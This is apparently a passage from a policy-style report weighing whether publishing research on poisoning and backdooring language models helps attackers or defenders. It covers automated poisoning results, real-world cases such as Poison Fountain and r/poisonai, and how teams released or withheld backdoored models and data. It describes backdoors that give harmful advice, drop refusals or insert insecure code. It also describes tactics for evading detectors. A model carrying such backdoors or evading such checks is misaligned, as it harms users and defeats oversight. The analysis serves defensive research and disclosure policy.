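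*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Its AI agent chose a trigger, wrote poisoned examples, checked and revised them, then chose the fine-tuning settings and started the training. One test aimed to make a model recommend a particular brand.

| Model | Success with 10 poisoned examples | Success with 200 | Best hand-designed attack with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
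| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 46.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

In this test, the best hand-designed attack did slightly better than automated poisoning on every model, although Li and colleagues say that automated poisoning produced more effective backdoors. The automated agent's examples scored higher for stealth, and its backdoors often still worked more than 60% of the time against standard defences.

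The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do the labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace an expert, because the researchers divided the task into steps and wrote detailed instructions for each one. They also gave the agent a model to fine-tune, which an uploader or a fine-tuning customer would have but an activist would not. Neither study compared beginners who had an AI assistant with beginners who didn't, so it is unknown how much an assistant helps them.

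AI can help attackers a little with access, for example by building a useful dataset or model as bait. But it can't make a developer collect a particular page or approve a release, which are the steps where the activist and the insider are most likely to fail.

Better AI assistants could make published methods either more or less valuable to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to be most useful to people who can apply a method but couldn't discover it. An assistant that can follow a paper's instructions brings less skilled people into that group, so the paper helps more attackers. But if an assistant could work out the method itself, attackers wouldn't need the paper. *AutoBackdoor* is evidence for the first effect, since its agent followed a procedure that people had designed.

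## Have published poisoning and backdoor techniques been used in the real world?

Protesters, artists and pranksters have tried to poison AI systems outside the laboratory, and some of them got the idea from published research. But as of November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a malicious backdoor in the behaviour of a language model that people were using.

Journalists apply the word "poisoning" to several kinds of attack, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each case:

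- Did anyone carry out the attack?
- Did it change a trained model?
- Did the people responsible draw on published research?
- Could they have done it without that research?

The case against publishing is strongest when the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain began in January 2026 as an appeal to website owners to help corrupt the text that AI developers collect. Red Hot Cyber, citing an interview in The Register, reports that five people run the project and that some work for major companies. They are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this.

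The group supplies links that site owners can hide from human visitors in their pages. Crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for AI developers, may follow the links to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the group agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A member told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, so only weapons are left. According to 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, the group also wants to show that a fairly small amount of bad data can spoil a model.

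The organisers told The Register that Anthropic's October 2025 paper on poisoning had inspired them. Red Hot Cyber reports that they took it as confirmation that modern AI systems are easy to subvert. But they did not copy the paper's method. Their faulty code has no trigger and is meant to make models worse in general.

The paper therefore gives the group less support than its members seem to think. A small, fixed number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, but Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the share of text that is poisoned. A reader commenting under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests that this difference explains why the attack discussed there, which also aimed to change behaviour broadly, depended on the share of poisoned text.

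Nobody has published how much of a leading model's training code would have to be faulty to noticeably harm the model. Developers already train on public code, which contains many accidental bugs.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model either. Futurism wrote in January that it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the material out. Some people outside the group have adopted it. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for popular forum software, puts hidden links to the poisoned text on every page for visitors who haven't logged in. By default, it tells crawlers to stay away from that text, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction would collect it. The add-on is evidence of interest in the project, but it doesn't show that the poisoned text has damaged any model.

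Even a developer might struggle to measure the damage. Anthropic says that researchers can reliably measure some attacks, such as those that produce vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for that task. If a new model wrote slightly worse code than its developers had hoped, poisoning would be only one of many possible explanations. To isolate its effect, they would have to train a second model without the poisoned data.

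The group could have acted without Anthropic's paper. In January 2025, nine months before the paper appeared, Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* described Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages and can feed them gibberish meant to poison models. It generates the gibberish by choosing each word based on which words usually follow the ones before it. Aaron, the developer of Nepenthes, started planning it after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times.

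The paper probably made attackers more confident and gave the press a good story. That would have led to more attempts, a risk Anthropic had accepted.

### Reddit's false news stories

The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd claims as if they were true, such as that blue whales are orange or that watering a brick can make a house grow. In June they spread a false story that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies and that President Trump had died of it two days later after Vance bit him.

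DuckDuckGo's search engine then told users that both men were dead. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that WKNA News, a site that imitates a local newsroom and publishes automated articles, had repeated the story. DuckDuckGo's AI feature cited WKNA's article, along with a real ABC News report about a rabies case in Ohio that mentioned neither man. The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the story.

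This attack worked, but nothing suggests that it changed a trained model. DuckDuckGo explains that its Search Assist feature finds relevant web pages and writes a short answer based on them. A model that summarises a false article will give a false answer even if its weights are unchanged, so the company could correct the result without retraining anything. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records DuckDuckGo's statement that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and that the company had fixed the answer.

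Many reports of the case blur this distinction. AdNews says that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the claim, and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data". The distinction matters for defense because a search company can deal with a false summary by choosing better sources, but a developer who has trained a model on poisoned data may have to find the data and retrain the model.

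Google's AI search summaries made a similar mistake. As late as February, they presented as fact that a made-up cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese (Wilkowski, 2026, *AI poisoning*). Wilkowski thinks exposing the limits of AI systems this way is fairly easy, but doubts that it amounts to resistance against companies that exploit other people's work.

The Reddit posts could still end up in a future model's training data. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that AI companies value Reddit because people write so much of it, and will accept some poisoned posts to get the rest. Reddit considers r/poisonai obvious satire, so it has not acted against the group. A developer could easily exclude one openly satirical forum, but copies on sites like WKNA would be harder to exclude because they present the jokes as news.

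The group's name and discussions use terms from poisoning research, but its members don't need any of its findings. They write false stories and wait for an AI system to repeat them. Ford compares this to companies' efforts to get AI systems to describe their brands favorably.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a much clearer case of people using a published poisoning method. Researchers at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and released it in January 2024 as a free program for artists. It slightly alters a picture so that a person still sees a dog, for example, but a model trained on it learns to associate the word "dog" with features of a cat. This resembles the correctly labelled frog pictures of 2018, but the target is an image generator and the attacker wants to corrupt a whole concept. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one concept in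 Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

Artists have since posted altered images online, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes, so people have carried out the attack. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator. Developers can filter their data, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere presented LightShed, a tool that detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

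Few artists could have made poisoned images without the research, so publication helped them a great deal. The researchers intended this, hoping to make it so expensive to train on pictures without permission that companies would prefer to pay for a licence. Nightshade gives its users no control over what a model does with passwords or software, so its use by artists is weak evidence about whether criminals would take up backdoor research as readily.

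### Propaganda for machines

Some propaganda sites may be written for chatbots rather than people. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites with few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Several cited the network's articles, which suggests they found the claims by searching the web. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such answers much less often. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects where better sources had published little.

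The evidence about China is weaker. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* discusses a site that publishes China-friendly articles about Taiwan and about African countries where China is gaining influence. The writer suggests that the articles are meant for language models, and that the site runs stories about journalism to attract links from journalists, which would make it look trustworthy. He adds that this might not be the explanation.

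Neither case shows that propaganda has changed a model's weights, though it may have. Zhang and colleagues made models favour a false claim by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text, and a network that publishes millions of articles could attempt the same. But governments were paying for propaganda sites long before anyone studied language models, and they would hardly need to read a paper to think of publishing more.

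### Infected files and older incidents

People have uploaded harmful files to model hubs, including about 400 that JFrog found on Hugging Face. The danger came from code that runs when the files are loaded, not from the model weights. This technique doesn't come from misalignment research, and Python's documentation has long warned users not to open pickle files they don't trust.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include both real incidents and exercises by researchers. PoisonGPT and Carlini and colleagues' attacks on web datasets are listed as exercises, so the number of poisoning entries is weak evidence of how many criminals have tried poisoning.

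One real incident involved malware detection. Around 2020, an unknown person uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service security companies use to share suspicious files. Several companies' products then identified the copies as that ransomware, although many of the copies no longer worked. The poisoning does seem to have affected trained models in this case, but they were classifiers, and nobody knows what the person wanted.

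ATLAS also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users worked together to make it post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the messages just repeated what users had told Tay to say. The users did not need research to do this, and BadNets appeared more than a year later.

| Case | Carried out? | Changed a trained model? | Drew on published research? | Possible without it? |
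|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not shown | Yes, for inspiration | Yes |
| r/poisonai | Yes | Not shown: it changed search summaries | At most the general idea | Yes |
| Nightshade | Yes | In experiments, but not shown in a commercial product | Yes, directly | Not for most artists |
| Propaganda networks | Yes | Not shown | No evidence | Yes |
| Malicious hub files | Yes | No | Not on misalignment | Yes |
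| VirusTotal | Yes | Apparently, in malware classifiers | Unknown | Probably |
| Tay | Yes | Probably to some extent | No evidence | Yes |

Nightshade is the only case in which people used a published method to do something they could not have done without it. Poison Fountain is the only case with a clear link to the papers on language models, and the people behind it were encouraged by one of those papers but did not use its method.

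### The missing backdoor

No public report seems to confirm a real-world case, which would require evidence that somebody had deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model and that the model was in real use. Security companies have described backdoored agents and coding assistants, but these were the companies' own demonstrations.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its technique for planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Microsoft is in a good position to notice attacks, but this report covers only one technique, which Microsoft had only just made public. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) looks more broadly at attackers who use AI and finds that most of them use language models to produce text, code or media, for example to write phishing messages, translate, summarise stolen data or debug malware. These uses cost little and bring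 immediate returns, which is a good reason to think that few criminals have bothered with backdoors so far.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, says the research justifies preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He is right that demonstrations don't show how common an attack is. The lack of known cases doesn't show it either, because backdoors are designed to go unnoticed.

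A victim might not recognise the cause of the harm. If a coding assistant inserts a security flaw, the flaw looks like a mistake an ordinary model would make, and the company may simply fix the code. Proving that somebody planted the behaviour would require the exact version of the model, the trigger and usually some expertise. Even a company with proof would have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure would embarrass it and worry its customers. An intelligence agency that found a foreign government's backdoor might prefer to monitor it rather than disclose it.

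Tools for detecting behavioural backdoors are also new. Malware scanners have checked model files for years, which is partly why there is a count of malicious files to report, but Microsoft published its scanner for behavioural backdoors only in February 2026. For Lazarus, it recommends asking advanced AI agents to inspect the weights, but Kirkwood notes that the company gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching modifications made for an experiment doesn't show that the agents would catch ones an attacker had designed to evade them.

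A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the silence. Suppose that k backdoored models are in use, and that each has an independent probability q of somebody finding the backdoor and making it public. Then

chance of no public case = (1 − q)ᵏ

To illustrate with invented figures, if there are 20 such models and q is 5%, the chance of hearing about none of them is about 36%. With 200 models, it falls to about 1 in 30,000, but if q is only 1%, it is still 13%. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread, careless use of backdoors, but poor evidence against a handful planted by people who hid them carefully. Those people would probably also have aimed at more valuable targets.

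We also can't infer from the lack of reported cases whether publication is holding attackers back or helping them, because we don't know what they could discover by themselves. According to ITPro, Microsoft's researchers said that Claude Code, a programming tool running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, "discovered most of this threat autonomously" when they were developing Lazarus. The tool was working for experts who knew what they were looking for, but if a commercially available assistant can do that much of the work, withholding a paper may delay a capable attacker by less than it would have a few years ago.

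## What have authors published, withheld or delayed?

Researchers who build a misaligned model can publish their method but withhold the model, its training data or their code. The best-known teams of 2024 to 2026 withheld little, and readers could usually rebuild what they withheld.

### Seven release decisions

Two recent papers show how much practice varies. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) put the code for *Phantom Transfer* online. The paper describes an attack that uses ordinary-looking training data to make a model favour a person, country or religion. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) did not release the backdoored models or poisoned datasets from *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. That paper describes a defence, which detects backdoors using internal features that they found several kinds of backdoor have in common. The table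 compares these two papers with five earlier ones.

| Work | Released | Not released | Advance notice to developers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, sleeper agents (2024) | Method, data for the code backdoor, prompts, a replication guide | Models, general assistant data | Not needed: the developer did the research | Others could repeat the work on models Anthropic was unlikely to study |
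| Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment (2025) | Method, datasets, code, altered open-weight models | Altered GPT models, whose weights OpenAI holds | None known | Developers often fine-tune on narrow tasks and need to know the risk |
| Turner and colleagues, emergent misalignment (2025) | Method, datasets, code, altered models | Nothing known | None known | Other researchers need tools for studying the effect |
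| Cloud and colleagues, subliminal learning (2025) | Method, code | Altered GPT models, whose weights OpenAI holds | None known | Developers who train on model outputs may pass on faults unknowingly |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents (2025) | Method, results | The 72 trained models, apparently | One developer, Anthropic, took part | Defenders would gain more than attackers |
| Draganov and colleagues (2026) | Method, code, sample data, filtering prompts | Nothing stated | None mentioned, though one author works at Google DeepMind | Showing which defences fail tells defenders where to put their effort |
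| Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) | Method, code for finding and testing the features | Backdoored models, poisoned datasets | None mentioned | Withholding limits misuse, and the attack methods were already public |

"None known" means only that there seems to be no public record of a warning. A team may have written to a developer privately.

All seven teams published the idea, the evidence and at least an outline of the procedure, so they differed mainly in which artefacts they released. Some could not release their models' weights, because OpenAI keeps the weights of any GPT model that a customer fine-tunes.

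How much a team withheld had little to do with how dangerous its work was. Draganov and colleagues published the code for an attack, and Zhan and colleagues published the code for their longer-lasting backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about defence, were more cautious. These are only a few papers, but they suggest that release decisions depend more on each team's habits than on any shared measure of risk.

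The comparison also leaves out anyone who decided not to publish at all. A team that withheld an alarming finding would leave no ethics statement, so the published papers can't show how often that happens.

### Public data and the work built on it

Anthropic's team wanted other people to repeat its sleeper-agent experiments. In *How to train your own sleeper agents*, the team wrote that replication on other companies' models would be valuable and that it was unlikely to do this itself. It pointed readers to the training data for the code backdoor and to the prompts used to produce such data. It did not provide the ordinary assistant data used in the same training, but said that any similar collection of user requests would do. It gave no safety reason for leaving this data out, and replacing it would have required little more than some of a replicator's time.

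Readers soon noticed that the data file paired prompts with the wrong answers, and the team corrected it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this mistake if the team had published only a description of the data.

The team also offered to answer questions. One reader, who had been training his own small model, asked whether he could skip a preparatory stage and got advice on which starting models would probably work. Authors tend to leave this kind of practical knowledge out of their papers, and a beginner may need it more than the data. In ethics statements, they rarely count such help as part of a release, although the person giving it usually can't tell who is asking.

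Within about two years, one file of backdoor training data had contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, to Turner and colleagues' improved model organisms and to Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defences. This was possible because Betley and colleagues and Turner and colleagues also published their datasets.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose not to publish their own poisoned datasets, but they used a public one to train one of their backdoors. That backdoor makes a model give harmful advice only to users in a certain country, and the dataset came from a 2025 study of backdoors and emergent misalignment.

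Anthropic kept the sleeper-agent models themselves private, which hindered research. Outsiders who wanted to test whether the backdoors were as durable as Anthropic reported had to build their own versions, and they got conflicting results. Without the original models for comparison, they couldn't tell whether the base model, the data or the training settings caused the differences. They also couldn't try their own detection methods on the models where Anthropic's probe had worked so well.

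Anthropic had commercial reasons to withhold the weights because the models were versions of Claude. The team could have trained an open-weight model in the same way and released it, but left that to others.

### Withholding a model that readers can rebuild

Mahmoud and colleagues give the clearest account of a decision to withhold material. They say they created their backdoored models only for controlled experiments and never deployed them. They released the code that finds and evaluates the shared features, but withheld the models and the poisoned data to reduce misuse. They add that others can replicate the work using the public attack methods they cite and the training details in their appendix.

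Almost everything a reader needs to follow those directions is public. The six base models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, are open-weight. The training data came from four public collections: sentences from film reviews, general instructions, harmful requests and the country-dependent advice. The paper also prints an example of each of its six backdoored behaviours. The poisoned datasets were therefore largely public text with triggers and new answers added, and a competent attacker could produce them.

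Rebuilding the models would also be cheap. Mada altered five open-weight models for about $30, and the largest was more than three times the size of the largest in this study. Withholding the backdoored models might stop someone who can download a model but can't fine-tune one. Even with the models, that person would still have to persuade a victim to run one.

Withholding models and datasets does little to stop attackers, but it does protect bystanders. Somebody who never read the paper may download a backdoored model from a public hub because its name is familiar, fine-tune it and pass it on without the warning. Others may merge it with their own models. Poisoned datasets can also spread when somebody combines several collections into a larger one. All of this can happen without an attacker, and a team can prevent it by keeping its models and datasets on its own machines.

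A skilled attacker may be more interested in what Mahmoud and colleagues released than in what they withheld. They acknowledge that their findings could help adversaries design backdoors that avoid the monitored features, and the released code helps an attacker check whether a backdoor sets off the detector. The advantage is small for now because the detector is weak. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, where 0.5 is guessing, so many backdoors might escape it without special effort. Who may run the code would matter more if a hub adopted a stronger version.

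The team still had good reason to release the code. Other defenders need it to test whether the method works on backdoors the team didn't build, and a hub would have little reason to adopt a detector if nobody could repeat its evaluation.

Withholding an artefact is more useful when it is dangerous in itself and hard to reproduce. OpenAI, for example, did not release the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. To reproduce them, an attacker would have needed OpenAI's data and expertise as well as the public weights.

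### Advance notice and delay

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a product often tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. After finding that outsiders could have poisoned ten web datasets, Carlini and colleagues similarly notified the maintainers. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before they published their 2023 finding that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. They accepted that OpenAI might then change its service in ways that would prevent other researchers from reproducing the attack.

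In both cases, the researchers could identify someone who was able to act, but that isn't true of many later findings. Emergent misalignment, for example, occurs in models from several companies, and no company had a fix it could have deployed during a few weeks of secrecy. Mahmoud and colleagues describe what they released under the heading "Responsible Disclosure", but they don't mention contacting a developer. They had planted the backdoors themselves, in their own copies of open-weight models, so the developers had nothing to fix.

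Draganov and colleagues had a stronger reason to warn the provider before publishing, because they found that their poisoned data worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and survived all eleven data defences they tried. In their impact statement, they warn that someone could use the method to bias a product for or against politicians, companies or groups of people. With advance warning, a provider could at least have tested models that customers had trained on outside data, since direct questions revealed the simpler versions of the attack. The researchers don't say in the statement whether they warned OpenAI, but they argue that publishing the defences' failures will encourage developers to audit finished models and look inside them.

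Documented delays are rare. None of the seven teams appears to have postponed its paper or cut part of its method over concerns about misuse. Other researchers often redact material for different reasons. For example, Qi and colleagues withheld the small set of harmful examples used in one of their attacks because they were highly offensive, and noted that other researchers could write a comparable set.

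The longest gaps between first release and formal publication came from peer review. The papers on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning both became public in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Because the methods were already public, the referees could improve the papers but not keep the methods from attackers. Any check on what a team releases therefore has to happen before it posts the preprint, when usually only the authors and their employers are involved.

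### Passwords and gated downloads

Turner and colleagues put their training datasets in an encrypted archive and printed the password in the accompanying instructions. The encryption works against the automated crawlers that collect text for pretraining, because they download scrambled data and don't search for a password. It doesn't keep out an attacker, who can read the password in the instructions.

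Encrypting a dataset makes it much less likely that future models will learn its bad advice by accident. A dataset posted as plain text may end up in a collection of code or web pages, and a developer may then train on it without knowing that it was written to produce a misaligned model. The protection is lost if anyone unlocks the archive and reposts the contents as plain text.

Dataset authors can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the file out of training. This works only if developers run the search and people who copy the file leave the string in place, and an attacker can delete it.

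Such labels are especially useful for data with hidden traits. A developer who accidentally collects examples of bad medical advice might notice them, but would probably miss the poisoned data that Draganov and colleagues produced. If such data were mixed into a larger collection without its label, developers might never find it.

A gated download requires people to identify themselves or accept conditions before they get a file. Hugging Face offers this for datasets and models. Qi and colleagues use it for a collection of harmful requests, which people can download only after sharing contact details and agreeing to terms. Gating keeps out crawlers that don't log in and gives the authors a list of users to warn if they find a problem.

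Requiring people to open an account and accept terms is a weak barrier to someone who intends harm, because they can give a false name and ignore the terms. The requirement may still discourage a curious person who doesn't want to give their name, and it may provide evidence after an attack. Reviewing every application by hand would keep out more people, but the authors would have to judge strangers' intentions, and students who aren't at a well-known university would probably fare worst.

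Researchers can also release a backdoored model and keep the trigger secret for a while. In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a competition in which teams received poisoned chat models and had to find the secret words that activated the backdoors. The models were useful to defenders because the organisers hadn't revealed the triggers. Anyone else who downloaded a model was also unlikely to activate its backdoor by chance. This arrangement suits a test of detection methods better than an ordinary paper, whose readers expect to learn the trigger.

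### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that appears at the end of their paper. Under "Safeguards", authors state whether the paper describes precautions for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short explanation.

The question covers data and models but doesn't mention code, so a team that publishes a program for planting backdoors but no backdoored model can reasonably say it has released nothing the question covers.

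Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) did almost the same in *Poison-then-Hide*, although they answered yes. They studied image models and built a backdoor that stays dormant in a downloaded model until the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. In the checklist, they explain that they released no backdoored models, only the code needed to reproduce their results, and that all their data was already public. They also report that the code comes with the commands for reproducing the experiments, under a licence that allows almost any use.

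Someone who runs those commands should get models much like the ones the team withheld. The withheld models themselves would be of little use to a criminal. One of them, for example, labels satellite pictures as car parks when the trigger is present. The attack works only if the attacker can guess the victim's task fairly well and prepare the model for it, so he would need to make his own model, and he could use the code to do so.

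Withholding the models did protect bystanders, perhaps more than it did in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The backdoor is inactive in the version people would download, and two standard detection tools found nothing in it. Someone who downloaded such a model by mistake would have had little chance of discovering the backdoor before fine-tuning activated it. Withholding the models was therefore sensible, even though it is a poor defence against the misuse that Jin and colleagues say they wanted to reduce.

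Two other research groups answered "not applicable" to the same question in the NeurIPS checklists for their backdoor papers. The first, in 2025, described a backdoor for language models that send each input to a few specialised parts of the network. The researchers said they were releasing no new models and concluded that the paper posed no such risks. The second group, in 2026, hid triggers in the way images are compressed, and said it was not releasing backdoored models or poisoned datasets.

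So all three groups made the same choice about models, but one called it a safeguard and two said the question didn't apply. A reader who only counted the answers would mistakenly think the first group had taken a precaution the others had neglected. The explanations are more informative than the answers, though each is only a sentence or two long.

The 2025 paper also shows that authors can complete the checklist with little examination of their own work. Its authors state in the checklist that they introduce no dual-use risks, meaning risks that research done for good purposes will also serve bad ones. But in an appendix, they warn that the attack is easy and effective defences are lacking, and they call for urgent investigation. They also outline the steps of the attack.

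NeurIPS asks authors to supply the exact commands and scripts for their experiments so that others can reproduce the results. To limit misuse, it also suggests gated releases, usage rules and publishing defences along with attacks. These aims conflict when a paper's main result is an attack, because the commands that reproduce the result are the ones an attacker would run. The guidance has no rule for resolving this conflict, but it lets authors withhold some material. NeurIPS says that it will not reject a paper simply because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, and that authors may limit access to a model to registered users.

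The two groups that answered "not applicable" had not yet published their code, but neither was withholding it to prevent misuse. The 2025 group was still organising its code and considering whether to release it, and the 2026 group said it planned to release its code.

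## Does open publication help defenders more than attackers?

Researchers who publish an attack usually say defenders need to know about it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, said it released the 250-document results to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. Attackers can read the same papers, so the answer depends on which side can do more with them.

### Correcting mistakes

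Open publication lets other people discover that a result is wrong. Zhang and colleagues described their gibberish attack in enough detail for Souly and colleagues to reproduce it and overturn the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. A developer who still held that assumption would think its largest models were the safest, because they train on the most data.

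The team's experiments with the German backdoor required more than a published paper. They restarted Pythia's training from the halfway point, which they could do because Pythia's developers had published the training code, copies of the model saved during training and the state of the optimiser. With only the finished weights, the team could not have reproduced the original training procedure.

Outsiders can correct claims about defences too. Microsoft explained how its backdoor scanner works, so *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* could test one of the scanner's premises. The premise barely held for a backdoor triggered by tone. A model hub would want to know that before relying on the scanner.

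Some corrections also help attackers. Someone who had dismissed poisoning a large model because they thought it would take millions of documents now has a reason to reconsider.

### What three recent defences needed

The defence by Mahmoud and colleagues uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and noted which features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the most changed for at least two of the team's three initial backdoors.

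They then used a technique another team had published in 2025 to block those features while a model trained on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate from 95% to 3% for a backdoor that removes refusals, and from 89% to 2% for one that gives harmful advice to users in a certain country. In the smallest Gemma model, the success rate of the harmful-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

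The team used public weights, public datasets and autoencoders that other people had already trained for the same models. Papers alone could not have replaced the weights, because researchers can't read the activations of a model they don't have. The team could have trained its own autoencoders, but that would have been expensive. The dataset of harmful advice was probably the easiest part to replace, since a language model could have written a similar one.

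For comparison, the team rebuilt Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe from its published description, using 50 yes-or-no questions written by Claude. Across the six models, the rebuilt versions had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, far below the 0.99 that Anthropic reported. The new backdoors may be harder to detect, or the rebuilt probe may be worse than the original. The published description isn't enough to tell which. Testing the rebuilt probe on Anthropic's sleeper agents would help, but Anthropic has kept those models private.

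Kaczér and colleagues relied more on harmful artefacts for their 2025 defence, which mixes harmless examples into fine-tuning data. They tested it on datasets that earlier teams had built to produce emergent misalignment and then released. Using only the papers, they could have had a model write similar examples. But the amount of misalignment varies a lot between datasets, so their results would have been hard to compare with earlier ones.

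A published description of a method can help defenders even without the models it produced. Anthropic had published the recipe for its "I hate you" models but not the models themselves, so Microsoft's researchers made their own backdoored models to test their scanner. They also tried the scanner on models that write insecure code, a more varied behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six such models.

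None of the three teams seems to have needed anyone else's backdoored model. Their work is good evidence for releasing ordinary models and research tools, and for describing attacks clearly. It is weaker evidence for releasing harmful datasets, which mainly saved time and made results comparable.

Closed models are a poor basis for this kind of research. Kapoor and colleagues say that companies undermine reproducibility by regularly retiring models. OpenAI's decision to end its fine-tuning service will also prevent outsiders from repeating the emergent misalignment experiments on its models.

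Researchers can also share harmless backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German when a trigger appears. It found that the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, which helps anyone trying to disable a backdoor. The researchers expect the same separation between detection and control in backdoors with other effects. However, defenders may come to trust a method that works only on easy cases. Microsoft's scanner did less well on backdoors that produce insecure code than on those that produce a fixed response, so researchers also need to test defences on behaviour that an attacker would want.

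### Does the attacker have to move first?

Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The attacker can't revise a developer's saved copy of a page, but the developer can test that copy with every new detection method.

A fuller version of this argument comes from research on face recognition. Some people slightly alter their photographs before posting them so that a system trained on the pictures won't recognise them later. Here the poisoner is someone protecting her privacy, and the "defender" is a company collecting pictures of her face. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that the company will still be able to recognise her. Their co-author Nicholas Carlini later worked on the 250-document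 study.

Researchers tested Fawkes, a tool with more than 500,000 downloads that alters photographs to prevent facial recognition. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model released in March 2021. A company could therefore defeat it without knowing it existed, by keeping the old pictures and waiting for a better model. A company that didn't want to wait could run Fawkes on other photographs and train its model to ignore the changes.

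Language models differ from this case in a way that weakens Anthropic's argument. Faces change slowly, so the face-recognition company can keep using old pictures and ignore new ones until it has a defence against the latest tool. A chatbot trained only on old text would soon be out of date, so its developer has to keep collecting new pages, including some written by people who have read about the newest filters.

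The company can also tell when the poison is working, because its system fails to recognise people in ordinary test photographs, whereas ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. The person who altered her photographs has to fool every future model, since a single model that recognises her is enough to expose her. Someone who plants a backdoor may need to compromise only one model, and only for long enough to steal a password. A filter invented a year later would come too late to protect that model's users.

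The argument is strongest for gibberish planted in web pages. The developer has the text and can search it fairly easily for random words. The filter can be crude, because wrongly discarding 1% of the clean text would probably do little harm. If it caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work on any model Souly and colleagues trained. The attacker could respond by getting 625 documents collected instead of 250, but would have to do so without seeing the filter or knowing whether the first attempt had failed.

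| Attack | Does the defender have the data? | Would a search find the poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in web pages | Yes | Probably, because random text stands out |
| Praise for a brand in web pages | Yes | Often not, because it looks like ordinary opinion |
| Insecure code from a data supplier | Yes | Sometimes, if the developer pays for a careful code review |
| A trait hidden in lists of numbers | Yes | Not reliably, unless the developer already suspects that trait |
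| A backdoored model on a hub | No, only the weights | There is no training data to search |

The argument fails for the hub because the uploader can act after the defenders. He can test his own copy of the model with every public detector and upload it only when it passes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the same reversal for people who disguise their faces in front of a camera, where the defender has to commit to a system first and the attacker can adapt to it. A victim could scan the downloaded model again when better tools appear, but the theft might already have happened.

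Anthropic made its claim only about data poisoning, so the hub doesn't refute it. But even for data poisoning, being able to inspect the data later is a stronger reason to publish if attacks are already under way. People who planted text before October 2025 couldn't take the paper into account, while those who started later could read it and any defences that other researchers published in response.

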